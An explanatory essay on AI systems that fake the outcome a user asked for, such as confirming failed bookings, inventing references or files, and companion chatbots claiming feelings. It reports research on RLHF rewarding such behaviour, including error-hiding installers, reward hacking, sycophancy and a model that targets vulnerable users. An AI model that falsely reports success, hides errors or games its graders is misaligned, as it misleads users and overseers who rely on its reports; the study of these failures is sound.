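# When AI Systems Fake the Outcome a User Wanted

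## What substitution is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Substitution happens when an AI system gives a user a convincing imitation of the outcome they asked for without telling them it is an imitation. Most of these systems are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) or products that companies build on them, such as chatbots, coding assistants and companion apps. Developers train many of these systems partly on how pleased people are with the results. People can only judge what they see, so a good enough imitation may earn the same approval as the real outcome.

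A user asks an assistant to book a flight. The assistant calls the booking tool, gets an error, and replies "booked". Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built this situation as an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with simulated users who could not see the error. Something similar happened in a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes that was not designed to produce it. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. An agent is a language model that acts through tools and then reports to the user. The agent in this test clicked "Pay" on a travel site, and the browser tool returned advice to take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then said it could see a message confirming payment. The next snapshot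 still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, reported a reservation page without checking, and created two entries in a real Google Calendar with flight times and the status "confirmed". It then told the user that the booking was complete.

A second user asks for references on sleep and memory and gets five entries with authors, journals and years, but two of the papers do not exist. Agents that can write files sometimes go further. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked agents to download and analyse documents that were not on the web. Agents using ten of the eleven models tested wrote the document themselves in some runs and passed it off as the download.

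In the last case, a companion chatbot, which a company offers as a friend or partner, tells its user that it missed them. Claire Boine, a law researcher quoted in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, downloaded the companion app Replika and within two minutes received a message that began "I miss you", though she had hardly had time to be away. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) studied 16 young adults in romantic relationships with chatbots and found that some of the chatbots also claimed to need their users' care.

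### Outcome, evidence, report and rating

Four things get confused in each case. The *outcome* is the state of the world the user wanted. *Evidence* is anything that bears on whether the outcome occurred, such as a tool's return message or a file on disk. The *report* is what the system tells the user. The *rating* is the user's response, which may be a thumbs-up, a preference for one answer over another, or more use of the product. A *satisfaction signal* is any rating that developers use to train or select a system.

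| Case | Outcome wanted | Evidence | Report | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | A reservation in the airline's records | The tool's error message, out of the user's sight | "Booked" | A thumbs-up, before the trip |
| References | Real papers that support the point | Library catalogues and journal sites, if the user looks | A list of plausible entries | Approval of a full list |
| Companion | Someone who noticed the user was away | Nothing the user could inspect | "I missed you" | A longer conversation |

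In these terms, substitution means changing the outcome while the evidence or the report hides the change. The definition doesn't depend on the user's rating, so a suspicious user who presses thumbs-down has still received a substitute. Ratings matter because they may explain why systems come to behave this way, and for companion apps, time spent can serve as the rating. Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research in which chatbots responded to a user's goodbye with emotional pressure or similar tactics. Users stayed longer and exchanged more messages than in control conversations without these tactics.

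A false report is easier to detect when the agent hasn't also faked the evidence. When the tool log holds an error and the assistant writes "booked", anyone who opens the log will find the failure. The calendar entries in the safety institutes' test are worse, because a user who checks the calendar finds false confirmation that the agent put there. Evidence can also be genuine but insufficient to support the claim. In one database task in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent's two relevant tests passed and it announced that all tasks were complete, but for tables with a certain kind of key, its code stopped before creating the required indexes.

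Even when only the report is at fault, it can depart from the evidence in different ways. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on phone calls, includes a conservative review that found 27 clear mismatches between what agents said and what they did. Fourteen were claims with no tool result behind them, four contradicted a result the agent had received, and nine announced something too early or misdescribed the existing state. The numbers are small, but unsupported claims were more common in this sample than claims that contradicted a tool result.

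A failed action and a false account of it are separate events, and *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for agents, labels them separately. Suppose an agent with read-only access tries to edit a title, gets a permission error, and tells the user that the title has changed. The attempt is a mistake about what the agent can do. Substitution begins with the message to the user. It can also be partial, as when three of five files upload and the agent reports that all five did.

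Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, names the two ways a failed task can end. In a *false success*, the agent claims to have completed the task, but the system's state shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. In an *honest failure*, the agent admits that it could not do the task or hands it to a person. The database serves as *ground truth*, a record of what happened that does not depend on what the agent says.

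A case is not substitution if the model discloses that the result is a stand-in. In the download tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 often wrote a stand-in file too, but it consistently labelled the contents as synthetic, and Guo and colleagues counted that as honest. Some evasions are not substitution either. The model that Williams and colleagues trained sometimes responded to a booking error by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is manipulative and hides the error, but the model does not pretend that a booking was made.

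Guo and colleagues also give the idea a compact form. Let Φ be a function that scores a task 1 for success and 0 for failure, given the goal *g* and something to judge by. Their condition is

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*),

where *R* is the agent's final report and *τ* is the full record of its states, actions and observations. With only two scores possible, the inequality holds in exactly one situation: the task succeeded judging by the report and failed judging by the record. They call this "agentic upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from a boss, though whether it deserves the word deception is a further question.

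The formula works for the booking case but fits the companion case badly. No log entry would show whether a chatbot had missed anyone, so there is nothing obvious to use as *τ*. It is also unclear what outcome the user wanted. Jaime Banks, a communications researcher, interviewed users of a companion app as it shut down. Banks told Nature, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that these users knew the chatbot was not a person. If they wanted role-play, they received the outcome they wanted, but not if they wanted to be missed.

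A rating can also fail to match the outcome when no substitution has occurred. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a "phantom booking" in a customer-service test. The agent correctly refused several forbidden requests and proposed a new flight for $186. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn in which to book the flight. The agent still received full marks because of a flaw in the test, which checked only that it had made no forbidden changes.

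### How the systems learn, act and get graded

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards actions that earn higher rewards. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the reward comes from people's judgements. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), on work done with DeepMind, describes a repeating cycle. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. The system then works out the reward function that best explains the picks so far, and the program trains against that function. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 bits of feedback, which took less than an hour of one person's time. For language models, people compare written answers instead of clips, and developers can also collect thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users at no cost.

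The same project produced an early substitution. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it on video. The outcome was missing, but the evidence (the clip) looked right, and the evaluator's preference rewarded the clip. There was no report, since the robot had no language. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. Later theorists, including Lang, Foote and colleagues in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), call the evaluator's position partial observability, meaning that the rater sees only part of what happened.

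The robot hand is an old example from a small simulated system that began by moving at random, and it doesn't show how often current models do anything similar. It is useful because it is simple. People approved of clips in which the hand seemed to hold something, and that is enough to explain the behavior. We don't need to assume that the program had any notion of a viewer.

A modern agent works in a loop. The model writes some reasoning, then a *tool call*, which is a structured request such as "search flights on 22 May". Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before deciding on the next step. The complete record of this loop is usually called a *trajectory*, but a user often sees little besides the final message.

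The reasoning text is the model's *chain of thought*. Users often do not see that either, and it can contain what the report leaves out. In another of the safety institutes' scenarios, an agent had to email a new employee and attach the staff handbook. At step 11, the agent noted in its reasoning that it could not read the file and would not be able to attach it. At step 13, it told the employee by email that the handbook was attached.

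An *LLM judge* caught that one. This is a large language model that grades another model's output or actions, usually because there are too many for people to read. The judge had access to the tool call, which showed that the attachment field was empty. But Advani found that judges tend to take an agent's confident closing message as a sign of completion, and a false success comes with that kind of message.

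### Hallucination, sycophancy and reward hacking

Three older terms overlap with substitution. Each describes something different, so a single incident can fit two of them, or fit none and still be a substitution.

*Hallucination* is false content, whatever its cause. Invented references are both hallucinations and substitutions, because they take the place of the papers the user asked for. But a substitution can contain no false content. In another test that Guo and colleagues ran, the agent could not open the file the user had named, but a similar-looking file was in the same folder. Many agents took their answer from this decoy and let the user believe it came from the right document. An agent could copy every figure correctly and still mislead the user about the source. An assistant that books the right flight but adds a wrong fact about the airport has hallucinated without substituting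 anything for the booking. Advani makes a related distinction between false success, which arises in response to tool results and the state of the system, and ordinary hallucination, which can come entirely from within the model.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with users or flattering them. "I missed you" is flattering, and if the user wanted to be missed, it also substitutes for that outcome. But in one experiment by Williams and colleagues, simulated users asked about politics, and the trained model learned to guess their views and endorse them strongly, however extreme. This was sycophancy without substitution, because the users had given the model no task whose failure it could disguise.

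*Reward hacking* means scoring well without doing the intended task. The robot hand is both a reward hack and a substitution. A game-playing program that circles one spot to collect the same bonus repeatedly is also hacking its reward, but it isn't a substitution because it hides nothing.

The term "reward hacking" implies a cause, which makes it harder for an outside observer to apply. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) relays a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to review and fix. The tool reported all 80 done, with a full write-up, but had opened only 11. The anecdote is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the file count alone shows substitution. Calling it reward hacking in the strict sense would require knowing what the model's training had rewarded. In the same article, Yoshua Bengio,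 another prominent computer scientist, uses the term more loosely for models that take the path of least resistance despite their instructions.

Substitution is defined by what the user received and what they were led to believe, not by what caused it. The definition therefore doesn't explain why training on approval would produce this behaviour in systems that could often have reported the failure just as easily. It also leaves open when substitution amounts to deception, since the robot hand fits the definition but presumably had no intent to deceive, and how anyone can detect substitution when the report, and sometimes the evidence, comes from the system under suspicion.

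## Why training on satisfaction rewards the appearance of success

When a booking fails, training on approval pushes the assistant towards whichever message earns the better rating, and the rating depends on what the user believes after reading it. Lang and colleagues used a mathematical model to show why approval can favour a false message and to identify a condition under which it would not.

### What the rater sees and what the rater believes

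Take one complete run of the system, *s*, meaning everything that happened from beginning to end. Its return, *G*(*s*), is what the run is really worth to the person. The rater sees only some observations of the run, *O*(*s*), such as a log file or a closing message, and several different runs can produce the same observations. So the rater has to guess. Lang and colleagues represent the guess as a belief *B*, which gives a probability to each run that might lie behind the observations. The rater then values the run at its average return under that belief:

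*G*_obs(*s*) = the sum, over every possible run *s′*, of *B*(*s′* given *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s′*).

When comparing two runs, the rater in this model usually picks the one with the higher believed return, and does so more reliably as the difference grows. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore recovers *G*_obs, up to an additive constant, instead of the intended *G*, and trains the system to maximise *G*_obs.

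A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Its true value, *J*, is the average of *G* over the runs it produces. Its apparent value, *J*_obs, is the average of *G*_obs over the same runs. For a single run, the overestimation error *E*⁺ is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the real one, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error *E*⁻ is the amount by which the believed return falls short, or zero again. Averaging both over a policy's runs gives a simple identity:

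average *E*⁺ − average *E*⁻ = *J*_obs − *J*.

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two ways training can go wrong, both relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher apparent value and a higher average overestimation error, so the rater likes it more and overestimates it by more. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true value. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with a supervisor going through last week's work. The supervisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

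Their central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that a given state of the world always produces the same observation. Suppose one policy maximises apparent value but is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy has lower apparent value. Then the approval-maximising policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal one. This follows because the approval-maximising policy has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J*, so the gap between its apparent and true value is wider. By the identity above, a wider gap means that the overestimation error is higher, the underestimation error is lower, or both.

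The theorem describes where training would end up with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It gives no estimate of how close real training gets to that point or how large the errors are. It also assumes that raters calculate expected values. People don't, but Lang and colleagues expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. A false impression doesn't always mean the policy is bad. In one of their constructed examples, even the best available action looks better to the rater than it is.

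A more awkward limitation for studying substitution is that observations in the model depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions, so the model doesn't separately represent an agent simply telling the user what happened. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing when they aren't, but leave that problem out of the analysis. In simple cases, this is easy to fix by counting the message the agent has sent as part of the state.

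### An installer that hides its errors

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs a graphics driver on a user's computer and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The user reads only the log. If the agent installs CUDA in the normal way, the log records success or failure. If it adds a short instruction that discards error messages, the log records a successful installation but not a failed one. The agent can also stop after installing the driver, so a log that ends there could mean that it never tried to install CUDA or that it tried, failed and hid the failure.

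The driver is worth 1 to the user and a working CUDA installation another 10. A failed CUDA installation costs 5, and hiding the failure costs a further *r*, because the user would mind. A visible failure is therefore worth 1 − 5 = −4 overall. A user who sees a log that ends with the driver, and who suspects with probability *p* that it conceals a failure, values it at 1 − *p*(5 + *r*). Hiding the error beats showing it whenever that number is above −4, which works out as

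*p* < 5 / (5 + *r*).

If *r* is 5, the threshold is one half, so training favours concealment unless the user thinks that more than half of such logs conceal a failure. If the user attaches no extra penalty to the hiding itself, the threshold is 1, and training rewards hiding unless the user is completely certain. The truly optimal policy is to attempt the CUDA installation openly if it succeeds more than a third of the time. But when the user's belief is below the threshold, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. Small simulations by Lang and colleagues switched from hiding to open installation exactly where the formula predicts.

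Making users more suspicious does not completely solve the problem. Suppose CUDA rarely installs successfully, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. A suspicious user marks down the log from this honest choice because it looks like a concealed failure. RLHF then selects an agent that visibly attempts the installation even though the attempt isn't worth making, which is called overjustification.

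In another of their examples, no error occurs. The default log for a different package records only failures, so a successful installation leaves it empty. If the user is trusting enough to give an empty log a good rating, RLHF selects a policy that skips the installation. The user then wrongly believes the software is installed, even though the agent has made no false statement and hidden no message.

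An obvious fix is for the learning algorithm to account for what the rater could see, instead of assuming the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases, assuming they knew the rater's beliefs exactly. The agent learned the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, a version of the CUDA example, it kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the agent added the instruction that hides errors, so the ratings give too little information about how much the user objects to it.

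### A booking, with numbers

A booking assistant illustrates the same reasoning, using figures invented here rather than taken from Lang and colleagues. Suppose that 70% of booking attempts succeed. A real booking is worth 1 to the user, an admitted failure is worth 0, and a false confirmation is worth −5, because the user may arrive at the airport without a ticket. The user sees only the assistant's message and believes "booked" with probability 0.95, so they rate that message at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.70.

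| Policy | Apparent value | True value | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always write "booked" | 0.70 | −0.80 | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| Write "booked" only after a real booking | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |

The agent that always writes "booked" gets a rating of 0.70 every time, but its true value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.80. The honest agent gets 0.70 on the 70% of attempts that succeed and zero on the rest, so its average rating is 0.49, but its true value is 0.70. The dishonest policy is therefore rated 0.21 higher, although it is worse for users by 1.50. In Lang and colleagues' terms, this is deceptive inflation without overjustification, because the overestimation error rises and the underestimation error does not change.

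The result depends on the user's trust. A user who believes "booked" with probability *b* rates it at *b* − 5(1 − *b*), or 6*b* − 5. This beats the 0 for an admitted failure only when *b* is above 5/6, or about 83%. A user who knew that the always-"booked" agent succeeds 70% of the time would believe the message with probability 0.7 and rate it at −0.80, its true value, so the incentive would disappear. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the rater knows the policy and reasons perfectly, apparent and true value are equal, even if the rater observes nothing. They also call this assumption unrealistic.

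Training on satisfaction can reward a false confirmation even when users know that some confirmations are false. Suppose the agent gives a false confirmation after only one failure in three. "Booked" is then true in seven cases out of eight, and a user who knows this rates the message at 0.25, still above the 0 for admitting a failure. The honest policy would win if the trainer compared whole policies, with users' beliefs adjusted to each, because the occasionally false policy averages only 0.20 overall, against 0.70 for the honest one. Training that rewards one message at a time doesn't make this comparison. The more often "booked" has been true in the past, the higher the rating a false one receives. One remedy, called hindsight feedback, is to ask for the rating after the trip, so that users rate what happened instead of what they believed.

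### What a small model learned from simulated users

A language model may not learn a behaviour even when training rewards it. The booking experiment by Williams and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that ordinarily behaves well but is now well behind current systems. Another copy of the same model played the user. In each round, the assistant held many conversations, the simulated users rated them, and the researchers trained the assistant on the best- and worst-rated ones. Their training method uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it doesn't need paired comparisons.

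The simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned an error. Within a few rounds, the assistant had largely stopped mentioning errors and was confirming bookings that had failed. It also learned to avoid admitting errors by trying to talk users out of travelling, or by carrying on as if it had never called the booking tool, for instance by asking for more details.

This happened even though the training method relied on random variation in the assistant's replies rather than a search for new tricks, and almost all of the starting model's replies were unproblematic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theoretical account of when such amplification occurs. Its theorems, which concern agreement with users' false beliefs, show that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented among the replies that score highest before training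 starts. If the same holds for bookings, training will make a false "booked" common only if the model already writes it now and then, perhaps because it is imitating human text, and raters score those replies well.

In a separate set of conversations modelled on therapy, Williams and colleagues had most users give sensible feedback, but 2% approved when the assistant encouraged harmful habits such as drug use. The assistant learned to recognise these users from background information in the conversation. It encouraged harmful habits only with them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Such selective behaviour is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original. A booking assistant, by contrast, can falsely report success to any user, because no user can see the failed tool call.

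Attempts at repair had mixed results, and some backfired. When the researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations hardly declined. The model's scores on standard tests still improved, so the repair mostly made the problem less visible. The researchers also had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations that it judged harmful before the assistant could train on them. This stopped the false booking confirmations, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter often let through. Such a filter blocks one way of earning a good rating after a failed booking, but the assistant is still rewarded for good ratings.

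Williams and colleagues used simulated users, wrote the instructions that determined how those users gave feedback, and chose situations in which they expected trouble. They found similar behaviour after training Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training on ratings can quickly lead a model to give false confirmations. We can't infer from it how often this happened in products at the time, let alone how often it happens now.

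### A disputed experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. People judged the results but did not supply ratings during training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators recruited online had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Correct judgements earned higher pay.

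The training rewards were automatic stand-ins for human judgement. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models (programs that predict how people would rate an answer). One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare different models' answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the problem's two simplest available tests.

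| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

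Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so approval rose almost entirely because the output looked better. In the reading task, evaluators found the trained models' invented evidence more convincing than the original model's, and the trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently. The evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes in both conditions of the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original.

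Wen and colleagues presented this as the unintended result of a standard training procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). Carroll, who was also one of the two lead researchers on the booking experiment, takes the danger seriously. But after reviewing the code, the three argue that major bugs may account for a significant part of the findings. In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could respond to how persuasive an argument sounded but could not tell whether the answer was right. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, and the critics estimate that the missing text was needed to settle the question in about 88% of cases. A model in that position has very little chance of learning to be right, so about all it can learn is how to sound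 right.

The critics re-ran one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. With the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy then rose with the reward, to more than 70%, but this result doesn't isolate the cause. When the critics kept the newer model and the new instructions but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as reward rose. The missing text prevented the model from learning the task. It is still unclear whether it also produced the misleading behaviour, or whether that behaviour was peculiar to the older model and its instructions.

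They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain anything on the programming task. For that task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code, though they have not shown that it did. The original team replied that it withheld the passage deliberately, because real raters often have no time to check a long document, and that it had never rewarded deception as such.

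The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products that companies trained on user ratings. They question how strong the incentive is in ordinary training on the judgements of paid annotators, who can usually see more and take longer. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. A grader that can't see the passage is an extreme case of the partial view in Lang and colleagues' model, and Wen and colleagues measured what can happen when people then judge the result. Their results are poor evidence about training in which the grader has the relevant documents.

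### Thumbs-up data in real products

The best-documented case from a product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

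*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this can happen with any reward derived from people's preferences. The reward model learns to associate agreement with approval, and training can then penalise accurate answers that contradict what the user thinks.

The same preference affected OpenAI's decision to release the update. In a trial, the small share of users given the new model seemed to like it, and the company's automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. User approval had already helped shape the model, so using it again to justify the release could hardly correct an error it had introduced.

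OpenAI's account describes sycophancy and does not suggest that the model faked completed tasks. It does show that a large company put users' clicks into the reward and got behaviour that it had not intended and that its usual measures missed. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with a faked flight booking, because a traveller without a seat will eventually find out and be angry. It would help less with an invented reference that nobody looks up, and perhaps not at all with a companion chatbot's claim to have missed someone.

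*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a Meta model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, measured by how regularly and how much people used the characters. The main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences, and it was a rough guide even to those. On pairs of replies from live conversations, the last reward model with reported figures matched the annotators' choices 65% of the time.

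Version 12 shows the result of optimizing too hard for a reward model's scores. On conversations from real users, the reward model rated its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. In a week-long trial, however, use among active users fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testers, the reward model rated the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, and emoji use had risen sharply. The team now treats a score above 65% as a warning sign.

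Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a "love" emoji or another message within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They ended up using only the predictions of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation to select training examples. They consider it an open research question how to use such signals as a reward in reinforcement learning.

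Version 12 is a good example, from a product with millions of users, of apparent value rising while the real target fell. But that target was engagement, which is another satisfaction signal. The trial exposed replies that people turned out not to like, but a false statement that kept people talking would have raised the reward and passed the trial.

### Graders that nobody has to please

Much current training involves no human rater. Developers reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests, or have an LLM judge score its work. Lang and colleagues' argument doesn't require the rater to be a person or to feel satisfied. If a grader's rule replaces the rater's belief, the system still gets credit for what the grader can see. Wen and colleagues, for example, rewarded a model for programs that passed two simple tests. After training, its programs had fewer separate, readable parts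 and more tangled logic. In one case the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, though programs like it typically failed the evaluators' first test. As a check, the researchers also trained models on true correctness. These models improved at the tasks, and when they were wrong they misled people much less often.

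Pass-or-fail grading can also reward an agent for claiming success after it has failed. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else, and catches nine out of ten false claims of success. Admitting failure earns 0, while a false claim earns 0 if caught and 1 if missed, for an average of 0.1. A more accurate grader would lower that average, but never below the 0 earned by admitting failure. Admitting failure would score better only if caught false claims were penalized, and in this example the penalty would have to be more than a ninth of the reward for a pass. If the grader missed half of the false claims, the penalty would have to exceed the whole reward.

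Williams and colleagues expected their findings to carry over in part to paid annotators and AI graders, since both see only some of what happened and both make mistakes. They thought annotators offered one protection, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's own messages, by contrast, reveal a good deal about that user. Automatic graders don't reveal personal details either, but a developer may use the same one millions of times. If that grader has a blind spot, every training run can teach the model to exploit it, and there is no second annotator with different habits who might notice.

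## When a substitution counts as deception

An assistant that writes "booked" after an error has given the user a substitute, whatever caused the message. Philosophers, researchers and AI companies disagree about what else must be true for the message to count as deceptive. Some define deception by what the speaker intended, others by what the listener came to believe and why the speaker keeps producing messages with that effect. Showing intention requires evidence of how the model arrived at its message, while training records and users' reactions may be enough to show that training favoured messages that mislead people.

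### Definitions that require intention

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definitions. To lie is to tell another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. To deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose, knowing or believing it is false.

Deceiving someone, unlike lying to them, requires that they be fooled. Lying also requires a statement, but people can deceive through their actions, such as packing a bag as if for a holiday to catch a thief. They can also deceive by telling the truth, which philosophers call paltering. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with him the night before.

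The simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object could not lie, because it had no language. A coding agent might be paltering, or misleading with true statements, if it truthfully reports two passing tests and so lets the user think the whole task succeeded. Under the traditional definition of deception, neither system deceives anyone unless it can intend to.

Philosophers have loosened this definition in several ways. Thomas Carson's version requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true. Someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but convinces a friend that it is, deceives the friend if the bridge turns out to be dangerous. This version suits language models better, because we may doubt that a model treated the booking as successful without being sure that the model treated it as failed. Other versions also count it as deception to keep someone in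 a false belief they already had.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan went much further in 1977. On their account, you deceive people if you cause or allow them to gain or keep a false belief, or to lose or miss a true one, even if you don't intend to. A woman who is wrong about whether there is a talk on Friday, and passes on her mistake, has deceived whoever believes her. Many philosophers disagree and say she has only misled them. Mahon also notes that leaving someone ignorant of a fact may not be deception, since the person ends up with no false belief.

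Chisholm and Feehan are stricter about lying. They think a lie requires an assertion that the speaker believes the listener is entitled to take as sincere, which makes every lie a breach of faith. A chatbot's lines in an agreed role-play don't meet this condition. A "booked" message from a booking service comes closer because customers are entitled to rely on it, but the condition still requires a speaker with beliefs.

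To apply any of the intention-based definitions to software, we need a way to tell what a program intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that doesn't mention consciousness. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so its destruction was a side effect. The definition also covers means, so a robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans.

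Ward and colleagues tried the idea on GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that much stronger ones have since replaced. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana".

They also report a case in which the test seems to give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so a simple reading of the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. But editing a prompt to guarantee one outcome can change other things too, and it is at least as likely that the added sentence drew GPT-4's attention to what the text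 was about or led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a definition of deception from an earlier paper by Francis Rhys Ward and others, which uses a similar idea of intention. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour, so an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false.

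Their example is a small war game. An army is strong nine times out of ten. It gains 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army, but it sees only the move, so it attacks only armies that retreat. A weak army therefore scores 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends, and the enemy wrongly treats it as strong. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would do better to retreat and score 3. It defends only to prevent the attack, so this counts as deception under the definition.

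A booking assistant is in much the same position, since a false "booked" earns approval only because the word is usually true. The definition suggests testing whether the assistant starts to admit failures when it is guaranteed a good rating whatever it writes. If it does, it was writing "booked" to get a good rating. An assistant that writes "booked" every time also meets the condition about belief, because its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the booking went through.

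### Definitions based on effects

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in others as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. This definition avoids the problem of intention because it doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. They look for a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to create false beliefs and that makes sense as a way of promoting some other result, such as winning games, pleasing users or imitating text. Often training rewarded that result.

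One example from Park and colleagues is CICERO, a system Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England it would help defend it. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. CICERO had agreed to the invasion before it made the promise to England, so a later change of plan can't explain the broken promise. Under Park and colleagues' definition, this counts as deception whether or not CICERO had a mind.

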